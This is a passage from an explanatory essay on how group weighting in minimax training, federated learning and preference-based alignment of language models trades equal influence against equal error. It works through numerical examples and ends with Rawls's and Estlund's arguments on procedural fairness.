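1. Multiply each group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
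2. Adjust the model to lower the weighted loss.

An earlier algorithm picked out the single worst group in each round, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) describe the process in *Minimax Group Fairness* as a game in which one player picks the model and the other picks the groups' weights. In their version, the first player finds the best model for the current weights in every round. With K groups and losses between 0 and 1, the highest group error is within ε of the lowest possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds, or about 220 rounds for three groups and an ε of 0.05. The result is a random choice among the models from all the rounds. Some variants of federated learning use the same objective, with devices or hospitals in place of groups, although the standard method minimises an average loss.

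### Groups that want 0, 0.2 and 1

Suppose three groups of equal size want a model's single setting to be 0, 0.2 and 1, and each group's loss is again the squared distance between the setting and the value it wants.

| Training | Setting | Errors | Average error | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.4 | 0.16, 0.04, 0.36 | 0.187 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Minimax | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.09, 0.25 | 0.197 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

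Minimax training stops at 0.5 because any higher setting would raise the first group's error above 0.25, and any lower setting would raise the third group's error above 0.25. The middle group has no influence. If it moved its wish from 0.2 to 0.3, the setting would stay at 0.5, whereas with equal weights it would rise from 0.4 to 0.433. Minimax training also more than doubles the middle group's error compared with equal weights.

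Both influence and errors are unequal in the result, so it meets neither standard. No setting could make all three errors equal, because the first two groups have the same error only at 0.1, and the first and third only at 0.5. Diana and colleagues explain that minimax training generally equalises the errors of at least two groups, but not necessarily the rest. In their data on crime in US communities, three groups had nearly equal errors, and the fourth, communities where white residents were the largest group, had a slightly lower error.

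The next table shows how the weights get there with η = 2, if each round uses the best setting for the current weights.

| Round | Weights | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.305, 0.240, 0.455 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 0.394, 0.114, 0.492 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.475, 0.027, 0.498 | 0.503 |

The setting is almost right by the second round, but the middle group still has nearly a quarter of the weight, so a developer who stopped there would have a good minimax model with misleading weights.

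### When the final weights describe influence

The final weights might be read as each group's share of influence over the model. Sagawa and colleagues prove a result that supports this reading under certain conditions. The loss must be continuous and convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The set of possible models must also be convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions, there is a set of fixed weights for which the minimax model also has the lowest weighted loss, so the developer could have reached the same model by choosing those weights at the start.

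The best model for those weights must also be unique. Suppose two groups want settings of 0 and 1, and each group's loss is the distance between the model's setting and the one it wants, instead of the square of that distance. Minimax training gives 1/2, with equal weights. But with equal weights, every setting from 0 to 1 has the same total loss, so the weights alone don't determine the setting.

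A reward model that is linear in its features has a convex loss, but a neural network doesn't. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and a non-convex loss. The minimax model's worst loss is 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0, so no fixed weights produce the minimax model.

Group weights also matter little once a flexible network fits all its training data. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photos of celebrities, ordinary and minimax training both reached only 41.1% accuracy for the worst-served group on new photos. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, minimax training reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

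They also found that equal weights can be a poor substitute for minimax training. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy for the worst-served group was 64.8% when every group was sampled equally, 66.4% with ordinary training, and 77.7% with minimax training.

One refinement of worst-group training gives small groups extra weight, because models tend to do worse on new data from small groups than the training losses suggest. It adds C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. On a set of bird photos, this raised the lowest group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

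### The first methods for language models

Two methods from 2024 brought minimax training to language models trained on the preferences of different groups. A precursor, *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023), automatically sorts the training data into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, then penalises the difference. One group contains easier data and the other harder data, and they do not necessarily correspond to groups of people.

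#### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* applies the alternating update directly to a language model's loss on each group's comparisons. The paper abbreviates its method to GRPO, which more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated method whose groups are sets of responses. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that the unrelated method has trouble with diverse preferences.

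The robust method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. Unlike in the example with one setting, groups therefore don't have to share a compromise. They compete only over how well the model learns each group's preferences. If developers train only the last layer of the network, the loss is convex, and the 2024 paper proves that the highest group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds.

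In simulations with two groups, the robust method did only slightly better than weighting by inverse group size when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, weighting by size had no effect, while the robust method lowered the highest group loss. But a lower loss didn't always mean better choices. In some simulations, a version with squared loss overfitted and chose worse responses for the worst-served group than ordinary training did.

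The main test trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the country's most popular answer counted as preferred over another answer chosen at random. The robust method's gains for the worst-served groups, mentioned earlier, come from this test. The weights rose for groups 2 and 5 and fell for the other three. The model was already less accurate for groups 2 and 5 before the robust training began. If the numbering follows the paper's order of countries, these groups are Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets. The extra weight would then reflect how hard the groups were to predict, not a shortage of data.

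The test shows little about minorities within countries, because someone who disagreed with their country's most popular answer had no influence on the labels, however much weight the country received.

#### MaxMin-RLHF

The MaxMin-RLHF method of Chakraborty and colleagues infers each user's group from their choices, so it doesn't require group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it and repeats both steps. In tests with two simulated groups, every user was in the right group after four repetitions.

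The method then trains one language model for everyone. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the model for that group alone. The share of rounds spent on a group therefore acts much like a group weight, although the method doesn't gradually learn such weights.

The next table shows results for one pair of groups. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over those of the original model, Tulu2-7B, when judging by each group's taste.

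| Training | Reward model accuracy, groups A and B | Win rate, groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 66.8%, 70.4% | 56.0%, 52.0% |
| One reward model, ten users in A for each in B | 71.6%, 42.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | 57.5%, 60.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF does much better than the ten-to-one model for group B, but it appears to have used equal groups, so the first row is the fairer comparison. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF beat the model in that row for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and most of these differences could be chance.

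Choosing the group with the lowest reward also requires comparable scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would not change any of its predictions, but it could prevent the method from ever treating that group as the worst off. Developers therefore have to put the scores on a common scale, and the way they do this can determine who has influence. Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids this problem by comparing losses, which depend only on score differences.

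### Later methods

*MPO* (2025) links MaxMin-RLHF to methods that maximise a weighted sum of rewards. The two objectives are the same if the weights are chosen to make the sum as low as possible, as in group DRO. The paper says both approaches have practical limits and proposes mixing preferences in a later processing step.

Other work has broadened what the training protects against. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) addresses changes in prompts and preferences after training, rather than named groups. *TPO* (2026) uses a three-level method intended to make models reliable across user populations and settings.

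*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains one model that can follow many weightings of its objectives. The paper proves that a model close to the best possible for every weighting is also close to the minimax optimum, but the reverse isn't always true. The example with three groups suggests why. If the model had a second setting that affected only the middle group, minimax training would not reward improving it as long as that group's error stayed below 0.25.

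*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this gap by giving every group its own guarantee. The paper's method, GLHF, can give users different answers depending on their groups, which may overlap. The paper measures how well GLHF serves a group by *distortion*, which is the average benefit the group would get from its own best fixed mix of responses, divided by the benefit it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with that mix.

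With enough data, and if users follow the Bradley-Terry model, every group's distortion is at most

(s/2) · (e^s + 1) / (e^s − 1)

where s measures how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. The limit is 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.07 when s is 4. It rises because a person who always chooses the better response gives no sign of how much better it is. The statistical error for a group depends on how many of its members supply comparisons, so small groups wait longest for a useful guarantee.

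Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with GLHF, compared with 1.28 for a method that looks for the mix of coffees that no other mix would beat in a vote of the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the whole-population method left the worst-served group worse off than no training. The experiments compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups, so they don't show whether it would beat the two methods from 2024.

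### Noisy groups and extreme groups

A common objection to minimax training is that it rewards groups for being hard to predict. Suppose the middle group's choices are so noisy that its error is 0.3 higher at every setting. Its error at 0.5 would then be 0.39, the highest of the three. Minimax training therefore moves the setting to 0.41, where the middle and third groups both have an error of 0.345. This raises the middle group's weight from zero to 73% and the third group's error from 0.25 to 0.345, even though no setting can reduce the noise.

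The weights also no longer match influence. If the middle group moves its wish up by 0.01, the setting rises by only 0.0026. The same move by the third group raises the setting by 0.0073, although that group has just 27% of the weight. This is because training finds new weights after each change. When the middle group moves closer to the third, the setting has to shift further towards the middle group to make up for that group's noise, which cancels about half of the effect of the move. So even with a convex loss, the final weights measure influence reliably only if the developer keeps them fixed.

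#### Subtracting the noise floor

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the highest *regret*, a group's error minus the lowest error any available model could achieve for it. In the example, this removes the extra 0.3 and returns the setting to 0.5. They also construct a case with one noiseless and one noisy group, where the highest regret is 0.21 under minimax training and 0.03 under their method. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) adds that group DRO is especially sensitive to noise because the groups may be very different.

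Calculating regret requires estimating the lowest achievable error for each group. A developer can do this by training a separate model on each group's data, but the estimates are least reliable for small groups. An overestimate would make a group seem better served than it is and reduce its weight in training. Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case in which minimising the highest total error is arguably the right choice.

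Some methods deal with noise in the measurements instead of in the group's choices. *STaR-DRO* (2026) averages each group's loss over time, so one unusual batch has less effect on the weights. Averaging doesn't help with a group whose loss is always high. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a method for speech recognition, addresses that problem by raising a group's weight by less when the weight is already large.

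#### Limiting the power of the extremes

Subtracting noise doesn't reduce the influence of groups with extreme preferences. In the example with one setting, minimax training picks the midpoint between the two most extreme groups, whatever their sizes. If 98 people want 0 and two want 1, the setting is 1/2, and each person in the small group has 49 times the influence of each person in the large one. Using the midpoint also gives groups at the extremes a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

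Chakraborty and colleagues defend their objective with the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. On this view, unequal influence is acceptable if it protects the worst off. However, the middle group is among those that lose influence, and this may be only because its view is moderate.

Several methods limit the extremes' power by compromising between the average and the worst case:

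- *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* suggests minimising (1 − χ) times the average loss plus χ times the highest loss. With K groups counted equally in the average, each keeps a weight of at least (1 − χ)/K.
- Diana and colleagues minimise the average error while keeping every group's error below a cap.
- *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), on medical scans, penalises weights for moving away from equality so that they don't all end up on one hard group. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty. With no penalty the result is ordinary group DRO, and with a very large one it is equal weighting.

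Applied to the groups that want 0, 0.2 and 1, without noise, these methods give:

| Method | Setting | Middle group's weight | Change in setting if its wish moves to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.400 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| Minimax | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Half average, half worst case | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 90% average, 10% worst case | 0.460 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Highest error capped at 0.3 | 0.452 | 0.30 | 0 |
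| Penalty of 0.1 on unequal weights | 0.495 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

A group can have a guaranteed weight in the training objective and still have no influence over the model. If the objective is half average error and half worst-group error, the middle group has a sixth of the weight. But changing its preferred setting doesn't change the model's, because the other two groups' weights adjust to keep the setting at 0.5. The middle group regains influence only when worst-group error makes up less than a sixth of the objective.

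The cap has an even more lopsided effect. The average error would be lowest at a setting of 0.4, but the third group's error there is 0.36, so the setting rises until that error is exactly 0.3. Only the third group can then shift the setting by changing its wish slightly. If its wish moves by 0.01, so does the setting.

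## What has federated learning found about the two standards?

In federated learning, clients such as phone users or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a central server. Every federated system has an explicit rule about influence, which sets how much each client's update counts. Since 2019, researchers have mostly changed that rule to make the model's performance more even across clients. They have reported accuracy in detail but have hardly ever measured influence.

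### Federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which repeats three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to some or all of the clients.
2. Each client trains the model for a number of steps on its own data.
3. The server collects the clients' versions and takes a weighted average of their parameters, which becomes the next model.

Federated learning usually weights each client by its share of all the training examples. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* that the training objective is then the same as if the developer had pooled everyone's data. The alternative is to weight all clients equally.

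The number of training examples from a group may not reflect how many of its members will use the model. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) note that a phone takes part in training only when it is charging and connected to the internet. They imagine a system that trains mostly on expensive phones, where 70% of users are technical. Most phones in circulation belong to a population that is only 5% technical, but weighting by examples would fit the model to the users of expensive phones.

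The weights in the average also don't fully determine influence, because clients with more data often take more training steps. Suppose a model has a single setting, and the best value is 0 for client A's 300 examples and 1 for client B's 100. With squared distance as the loss, training on the pooled data gives 0.25. Suppose instead that in each round, each client makes one pass through its own data in batches of ten, and each step covers 0.2% of the remaining distance to that client's best value. A takes 30 steps and covers about 5.8% of the distance, while B takes ten and covers about 2%. Averaging the results with weights of 3 to 1 leads to a setting of about 0.10, because A's larger dataset gives it both more steps and a larger weight. If the steps are large enough for both clients to nearly reach their best values in every round, the setting returns to about 0.25.

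### Three rules that favour clients with high losses

*Agnostic federated learning* minimises the loss on the worst mixture of the clients' data. If the developer considers every possible mixture, this is minimax training with clients in place of groups. A developer who expects the mixture to stay near the clients' shares of the data can consider only mixtures near those shares, which also limits how much influence any client can gain.

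Mohri and colleagues recommend a penalty on mixtures far from those shares, because a model that depends heavily on a small client may do much worse on new data. In their census data, 413 of 32,561 people had a doctorate, so putting all the weight on that group would in effect train the model on 413 examples.

The argument for agnostic training uses two clients with equal amounts of data. In terms of preferences, one client always chooses response B and the other is evenly split between A and B. Pooled training predicts B with a probability of 75%, which gives log losses of 0.288 and 0.837. Agnostic training predicts 50%, which lowers the worst loss to 0.693, the lowest possible for the split client. This removes the split client's avoidable loss of 0.144, but it makes the model useless for the client that always chooses B, whose loss rises from 0.288 to 0.693.

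*q-fair federated learning*, which Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapts a rule for sharing capacity in wireless networks. It raises each client's loss to a power before adding the losses up:

minimise Σ p_k L_k^(q+1) / (q + 1)

where L_k is client k's loss and p_k is its usual share. Differentiating shows how strongly each client pulls on the model:

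Σ p_k L_k^q ∇L_k

Federated averaging weights the gradient ∇L_k by p_k, while this method weights it by p_k L_k^q. If two clients have the same share p_k but losses of 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio of their weights is 1 to 1 at q = 0, 1 to 2 at q = 1, and 1 to 4 at q = 2. As q grows, the method approaches agnostic learning over all mixtures.

*Proportional fairness* compares percentage changes. Zhang and colleagues define a client's utility as u_k = M − L_k, where M is a number above any plausible loss. A model with utilities u* is proportionally fair if no other available model has a positive average percentage gain:

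Σ p_k (u_k − u_k*) / u_k* ≤ 0

So for two clients with equal shares, a change that raises one client's utility by 2% and lowers the other's by 1% is an improvement. To find such a model, the server maximises Σ p_k log(M − L_k), which weights each client in proportion to p_k / (M − L_k). With M = 1, losses of 0.2 and 0.4 give weights in a ratio of 3 to 4, a much milder adjustment than q-fair learning makes. With a very large M, the method becomes federated averaging.

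The table below applies these rules to the earlier example, in which the groups want settings of 0, 0.2 and 1. It treats each group as a client with an equal share. Influence is how far the setting moves when a client's target changes slightly, divided by the size of that change.

| Rule | Setting | Errors | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.400 | 0.16, 0.04, 0.36 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
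| Proportional fairness, M = 1 | 0.443 | 0.20, 0.06, 0.31 | 0.32, 0.21, 0.48 |
| q-fair, q = 1 | 0.485 | 0.23, 0.08, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.14, 0.46 |
| q-fair, q = 2 | 0.496 | 0.25, 0.09, 0.25 | 0.46, 0.06, 0.48 |
| Agnostic, all mixtures | 0.500 | 0.25, 0.09, 0.25 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 |

The highest error and the middle client's influence both fall from the top of the table to the bottom. The two intermediate rules let a developer choose how far to make this trade, and both leave the middle client some influence. They differ for a client with no loss, which has no weight when q is above zero but keeps a weight proportional to p_k / M under proportional fairness.

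The weights again aren't a reliable measure of influence. They happen to match it for q-fair learning in this example, but for proportional fairness the weights are 0.33, 0.28 and 0.39, and the client whose target is 1 has 48% of the influence. When that client's target moves further away, its loss rises, which increases its weight.

### What the early experiments found

Researchers tested these methods between 2019 and 2022, mostly on small classifiers and simulated clients. The census task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Agnostic training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. Mohri and colleagues also trained a separate model on each group, which reached 73.6% for people with doctorates and 82.3% for everyone else. Agnostic training therefore left both groups about two points below their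 separate models, whereas ordinary training had left people with doctorates four points below and everyone else almost level.

The same comparison is less favorable on the language data, which combined documents with conversations. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Training data or method | Perplexity on documents | Perplexity on conversations |
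|---|---|---|
| That type of text only | 84.0 | 61.0 |
| Pooled data | 97.0 | 62.5 |
| Agnostic | 86.3 | 78.5 |

Documents were harder to predict than conversations, even for a model trained only on documents. Agnostic training nearly closed the gap between the pooled model and the specialised one for documents, but it opened a larger gap for conversations. The largest gap in log loss from a specialised model rose from 0.14 to 0.25.

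Li and colleagues aim to reduce the variance of accuracy across clients without lowering the average. They don't aim for identical accuracy, because they think it makes no sense to expect it from clients whose data vary so much. Q-fair learning cut the variance by 45% on average over four datasets. The clearest gain was on vehicle sensor data, where setting q = 5 raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients from 43.0% to 69.9% and lowered it for the best-served tenth from 95.7% to 94.0%. The average barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.7%. On a synthetic dataset, the worst-served tenth gained 12 points, but the average fell by almost two.

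Li and colleagues also compared q-fair learning with giving every client an equal weight. Equal weights made accuracy more uniform across clients on the training data but less uniform on new data. They suspect that fixed equal weights overfit to clients with very few examples, whereas q-fair learning reduces a client's weight once its loss is small. This is evidence against using equal weights to equalize error, but it doesn't address whether clients should have equal influence for its own sake.

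Zhang and colleagues checked proportional fairness directly by dividing a set of images among ten clients and measuring how much each client's accuracy changed when another method replaced theirs. The definition requires that the average change not be positive, and it was −2.2% for federated averaging, −1.3% for agnostic learning and −13.0% for q-fair learning. On a harder set of images, the requirement was met only approximately, as further training with the agnostic method produced an average gain of 0.05%.

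Federated averaging didn't always have the highest average accuracy in the paper's tests, even though it is the method that minimises average loss. The paper suggests that training may not have reached its optimum. One aggregation rule may therefore outperform another because it trains more easily, not because it divides influence better.

### Fair to hospitals or fair to patients?

A client is often an organisation that serves several groups of people, and a model can perform equally well across organisations but very unequally across those groups. Suppose two hospitals train a model that explains diagnoses. Patients in group A want brief explanations (a setting of 0), and patients in group B want detailed ones (a setting of 1). Each hospital's error is the average error over its patients, and training minimises the higher of the two hospitals' errors.

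| Group B's share at each hospital | Setting | Hospitals' errors | Errors for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 20% and 60% | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 10% and 30% | 0.3 | 0.13, 0.21 | 0.09, 0.49 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.3 | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.09, 0.49 |

In the last row, the hospitals have exactly equal errors, as they would with any model, because their patients are alike. But group B's error is more than five times group A's.

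In *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) prove when the two kinds of fairness coincide. They assume that members of a group have the same distribution of data at every client. Weighting the hospitals then gives each group a weight equal to the weighted average of its shares at the hospitals, so group B's weight must lie between its lowest and highest share. Minimax training across hospitals is also minimax across groups if some weighting of the hospitals produces the group weights that minimax training across groups requires. In the example, group B needs a weight of one half, which is possible when its shares are 20% and 60% but not when they are 10% and 30%. If every group has a client made up only of its own members, any group weights are possible and the two kinds of fairness always coincide.

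Their experiments with 40 simulated clients fit the theorem. Agnostic federated learning did about as well for the worst-served group as a method that targets groups directly, but only when each client held data from a single group. In the method they propose, every client reports its loss for each group it serves, and the server sets one weight per group. They prove that this produces the same model as pooling the data. But the method requires clients to know their members' groups and to reveal how well the model serves each group.

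The server also has to combine a group's losses across clients before setting the weights. When Papadaki and colleagues instead gave each group a separate weight at each client, the worst group's loss on one image dataset rose from 0.351 to 0.381, because each weight then depended on only a small part of the data.

*Friends in Unexpected Places* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024) observes that a model can treat demographic groups fairly across a state's hospitals as a whole but not at a hospital whose patients are unusual for the state. A developer who wants outcome parity therefore has to specify which groups should have equal errors, and whether across all the hospitals or at each one.

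### Rewarding clients for what they contribute

Some federated systems deliberately give clients unequal results. Papadaki and colleagues describe work on *collaborative fairness*, in which the performance a client receives should match its contribution to the model. The aim is to attract clients with useful data and discourage free-riders, who take the shared model and give little in return. Papadaki and colleagues object that this could further penalise clients whose members belong to the worst-served groups.

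The objection is even stronger for preferences. In the earlier example with one setting, the group that wanted 1 had a negative Shapley value. A system that rewarded groups by this measure would give the least to a minority for disagreeing. Rewarding contribution makes sense among firms that choose how much data to collect, but less sense among people who are only reporting their preferences.

Core stability, a condition from cooperative game theory, instead protects clients according to their numbers. In federated learning, a model is stable if no coalition of clients could find another model that would give every member more utility, even after that utility is multiplied by the coalition's share of all clients. Suppose two clients want a setting of 0, one wants 1, and utility is 1 minus the squared error. The client that wants 1 could get a utility of 1 on its own, or 1/3 after scaling,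 so it would object to any setting below about 0.18. The other two could each get 2/3 after scaling, so they would object to any setting above about 0.58. The condition therefore rules out ignoring the minority, but it is compatible with both the equal-influence setting of 1/3 and the equal-error setting of 1/2.

### Federated learning from preferences

Two related papers apply these ideas to language models, with groups of people as clients. The first, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025), used 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and treated each country as one client. The model, Gemma-2B-it, had to predict either the share of people choosing each answer or how the answers ranked by popularity.

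In each round, the language model answers some questions and the server sends the answers to every group. Each group scores the answers by comparing them with a prediction of its members' views and returns only the scores. The server combines the scores into one reward and uses it to train the model. The evaluation compared four rules for combining scores: the average, the minimum, the maximum and a new adaptive rule.

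The adaptive rule depends on a Fairness Index, which measures how similar the groups' scores are:

FI = average over questions of 1 / (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the groups' scores on a question divided by their mean, so the index is 1 when all groups have the same score. If the index is at or above a threshold, the server takes a plain average. Below it, the server gives more weight to groups with a history of low scores. With h_g for group g's past score and r_g for its current one, the rule is

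a_g = e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ e^((1 − h)/0.1)

reward = log(average of e^(a_g r_g))

A group's pull on the model is then proportional to a_g e^(a_g r_g). If one group's past and current scores are both 0.8 and another's are both 0.6, the lower-scoring group pulls about 11 times as hard. If the scores are 0.86 and 0.84, it pulls only about 1.3 times as hard.

The 2025 evaluation used a threshold of 0.9, which is less demanding than it looks. The server would treat two groups with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 equally, because their index is exactly 0.9. For two of the methods of scoring predicted shares, the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before this training began. The adaptive rule probably never switched on in those tests, which would explain why its results match those of the plain average.

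The clearest difference was in the ranking task, on a score that gives more credit for placing the most popular answers correctly. The adaptive rule had a higher average than plain averaging, 0.61 against 0.58, and a higher Fairness Index, 0.95 against 0.92. Srewa and colleagues write that it also had the best result for the worst-served group, but in their results table it scored 0.45, against 0.47 for plain averaging and 0.44 for the minimum rule. They acknowledge that the survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

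#### APPA

In April 2026, the same researchers developed the adaptive rule further in *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026). They raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested three language models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They reused the global survey and added OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with answers broken down by demographic group.

The higher threshold matters in the example where two groups want 0 and one wants 1. If a group's score is 1 minus its squared error, equal weights produce an index of 0.96. The 2025 rule would therefore keep the equal weights and the setting of 1/3. APPA would shift weight to the group that wants 1 until the setting reached about 0.42, where the index is 0.99. Beyond that point, APPA would return to equal weights, which would pull the setting back. APPA would therefore settle between equal influence and equal error, at a point that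 depends on the threshold.

These are the results for Gemma, with the average score first and the worst-served group's score second. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global survey, shares | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Global survey, rankings | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| OpinionQA, shares | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
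| OpinionQA, rankings | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |

APPA reports an improvement of up to 28% for the worst-served group, which matches the second row, where APPA scored 0.461 and plain averaging scored 0.359. But the untrained model already scored 0.434 for its worst-served country on that test. Plain averaging therefore left the worst-served country worse off than no training, and APPA improved on the untrained model by only 6%.

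The minimum rule sometimes beat APPA on OpinionQA. When predicting rankings, it did slightly better for the worst-served group with the other two models, by 0.294 to 0.285 and by 0.237 to 0.230. When predicting shares, it had a higher average with the smallest model, 0.823 against 0.780.

In three of the four rows, APPA has a higher average than the rule that maximises the average. If training with that rule had produced the best model for its objective, no other rule could have achieved a higher average on the training questions. Some of APPA's advantage therefore probably comes from easier training, as Zhang and colleagues suspected in their own tests, rather than from a better trade-off between groups. The results also omit the variation in scores between repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

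The Fairness Index can also differ between two rules even when the gaps in groups' overall scores are similar. In the first row of the table, the gap between the average and the worst-served group is 0.027 under the average rule and 0.026 under the minimum rule, but the indices are 0.9695 and 0.9995. This is possible because the index compares groups on each question separately. If one country scores higher on half of the questions and another on the other half, their overall scores can be equal while the index is low. The paper doesn't explain why the index is exactly 0.0300 lower under the average rule than under the minimum rule for all three models on this test.

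#### Outcomes without influence

Both papers measure how well one model matches several groups' views, so their evidence is about outcomes. That evidence is indirect because the groups' views are predictions. Many countries answered only some of the survey questions, so a separate model, PluralLLM, fills in the missing answers. The researchers use its predictions both to train the language model and to test it. If PluralLLM's predictions for a country are wrong, the language model could score well for that country without matching its people's views. PluralLLM was also trained by federated averaging, so a country's influence depends on that earlier training as well as on the rule for combining scores.

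The average rule weights each country equally, whatever its population, and a minority within a country affects the average only through the national figures. OpinionQA's groups also overlap. A white Protestant man from the South, for instance, belongs to at least four.

Neither paper measures influence. *APPA* includes a formula for each group's pull on the model during training but doesn't report the values. It also notes that the group with the largest a_g may not have the strongest pull on every question, because the pull also depends on the current scores. To measure influence, Srewa and colleagues could have changed one country's predicted answers, retrained the model and recorded how much the model's answers changed. Each of their training runs used a single GPU, so this test would have been feasible for at least a few countries.

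## Why might an equal say matter apart from the results it brings?

Suppose a reward model predicted every group's preferences equally well without using labels from any of them. It would meet outcome parity, but no group would have had a say in it. Philosophers of democracy disagree about whether anything would be missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy separates instrumental justifications, which compare democracy's outcomes with those of other methods, from intrinsic ones, which appeal to values in the method itself. A case for equal influence that doesn't depend on its effect on error has to be intrinsic.

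Most of these arguments concern laws, which bind people whether or not they agree. The arguments apply to a model only to the extent that people have to live with one common answer.

### Is there a right answer apart from the procedure?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls classified procedures by whether there is an independent standard for judging their results. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last piece, the slices should come out equal. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because equal slices are fair regardless of the procedure, and this procedure reliably produces them. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes fails to do so. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and any result of a fair procedure is fair. Rawls's example is a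 series of fair bets, after which any distribution of the money is fair.

A fair bet justifies an outcome only if the bet was actually made and decided that outcome. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) imagines losing a watch to his uncle on a coin flip, when the uncle never checks the result and would have taken the watch anyway. The uncle ends up with what a fair bet would have given him, but the bet isn't why he has it. By the same reasoning, a vote that never took place can't make a model legitimate, even if the model happens to match what an equally weighted vote would have chosen.

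Training a reward model can fit either of Rawls's last two categories. If the aim is to find out what each group prefers, the preferences are an independent standard and the procedure is imperfect. But in the earlier example with one setting, where two groups want 0 and one wants 1, knowing every preference exactly doesn't determine the setting. Someone who thinks there is no right compromise until the groups have had their say can object only to how the developers arrived at 1/3, not to the fact that it leaves one group with four times the error of the others.

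Rawls's distinction doesn't establish that equal votes are the fair procedure. Li (2022) calls Rawls's conclusion "at best agnostic", because Rawls thought limits on one person, one vote could be consistent with justice.

### Why not flip a coin?

Estlund argues that the value of democracy can't lie in its fairness alone. A popular defence of democracy is that it gives everyone an equal chance to influence the decision, so the result is fair even if it isn't especially wise. Estlund objects that a coin flip between the options is fair in the same way, since nobody has any chance of influencing it. A coin flip would also save the cost of campaigns and elections, yet hardly anyone would accept being governed by one.

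He supports this with an account of when people turn to fair procedures. Suppose a group has to decide whether to hike across an island. If everyone agrees on the best choice, they make it. If they disagree but recognise an expert, they ask the expert, and if there is no expert, they might send scouts. They fall back on a procedure whose sole merit is that it treats them alike only when they can't agree on any way of finding a good answer.

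Estlund defines a fully fair procedure as one whose results would not change if any feature of the people involved changed. A coin flip meets this definition, but majority rule meets it only in part, because it responds to the votes, though it ignores who cast each one. He argues that fairness can't justify this responsiveness, which comes from the view that results should reflect what people choose.

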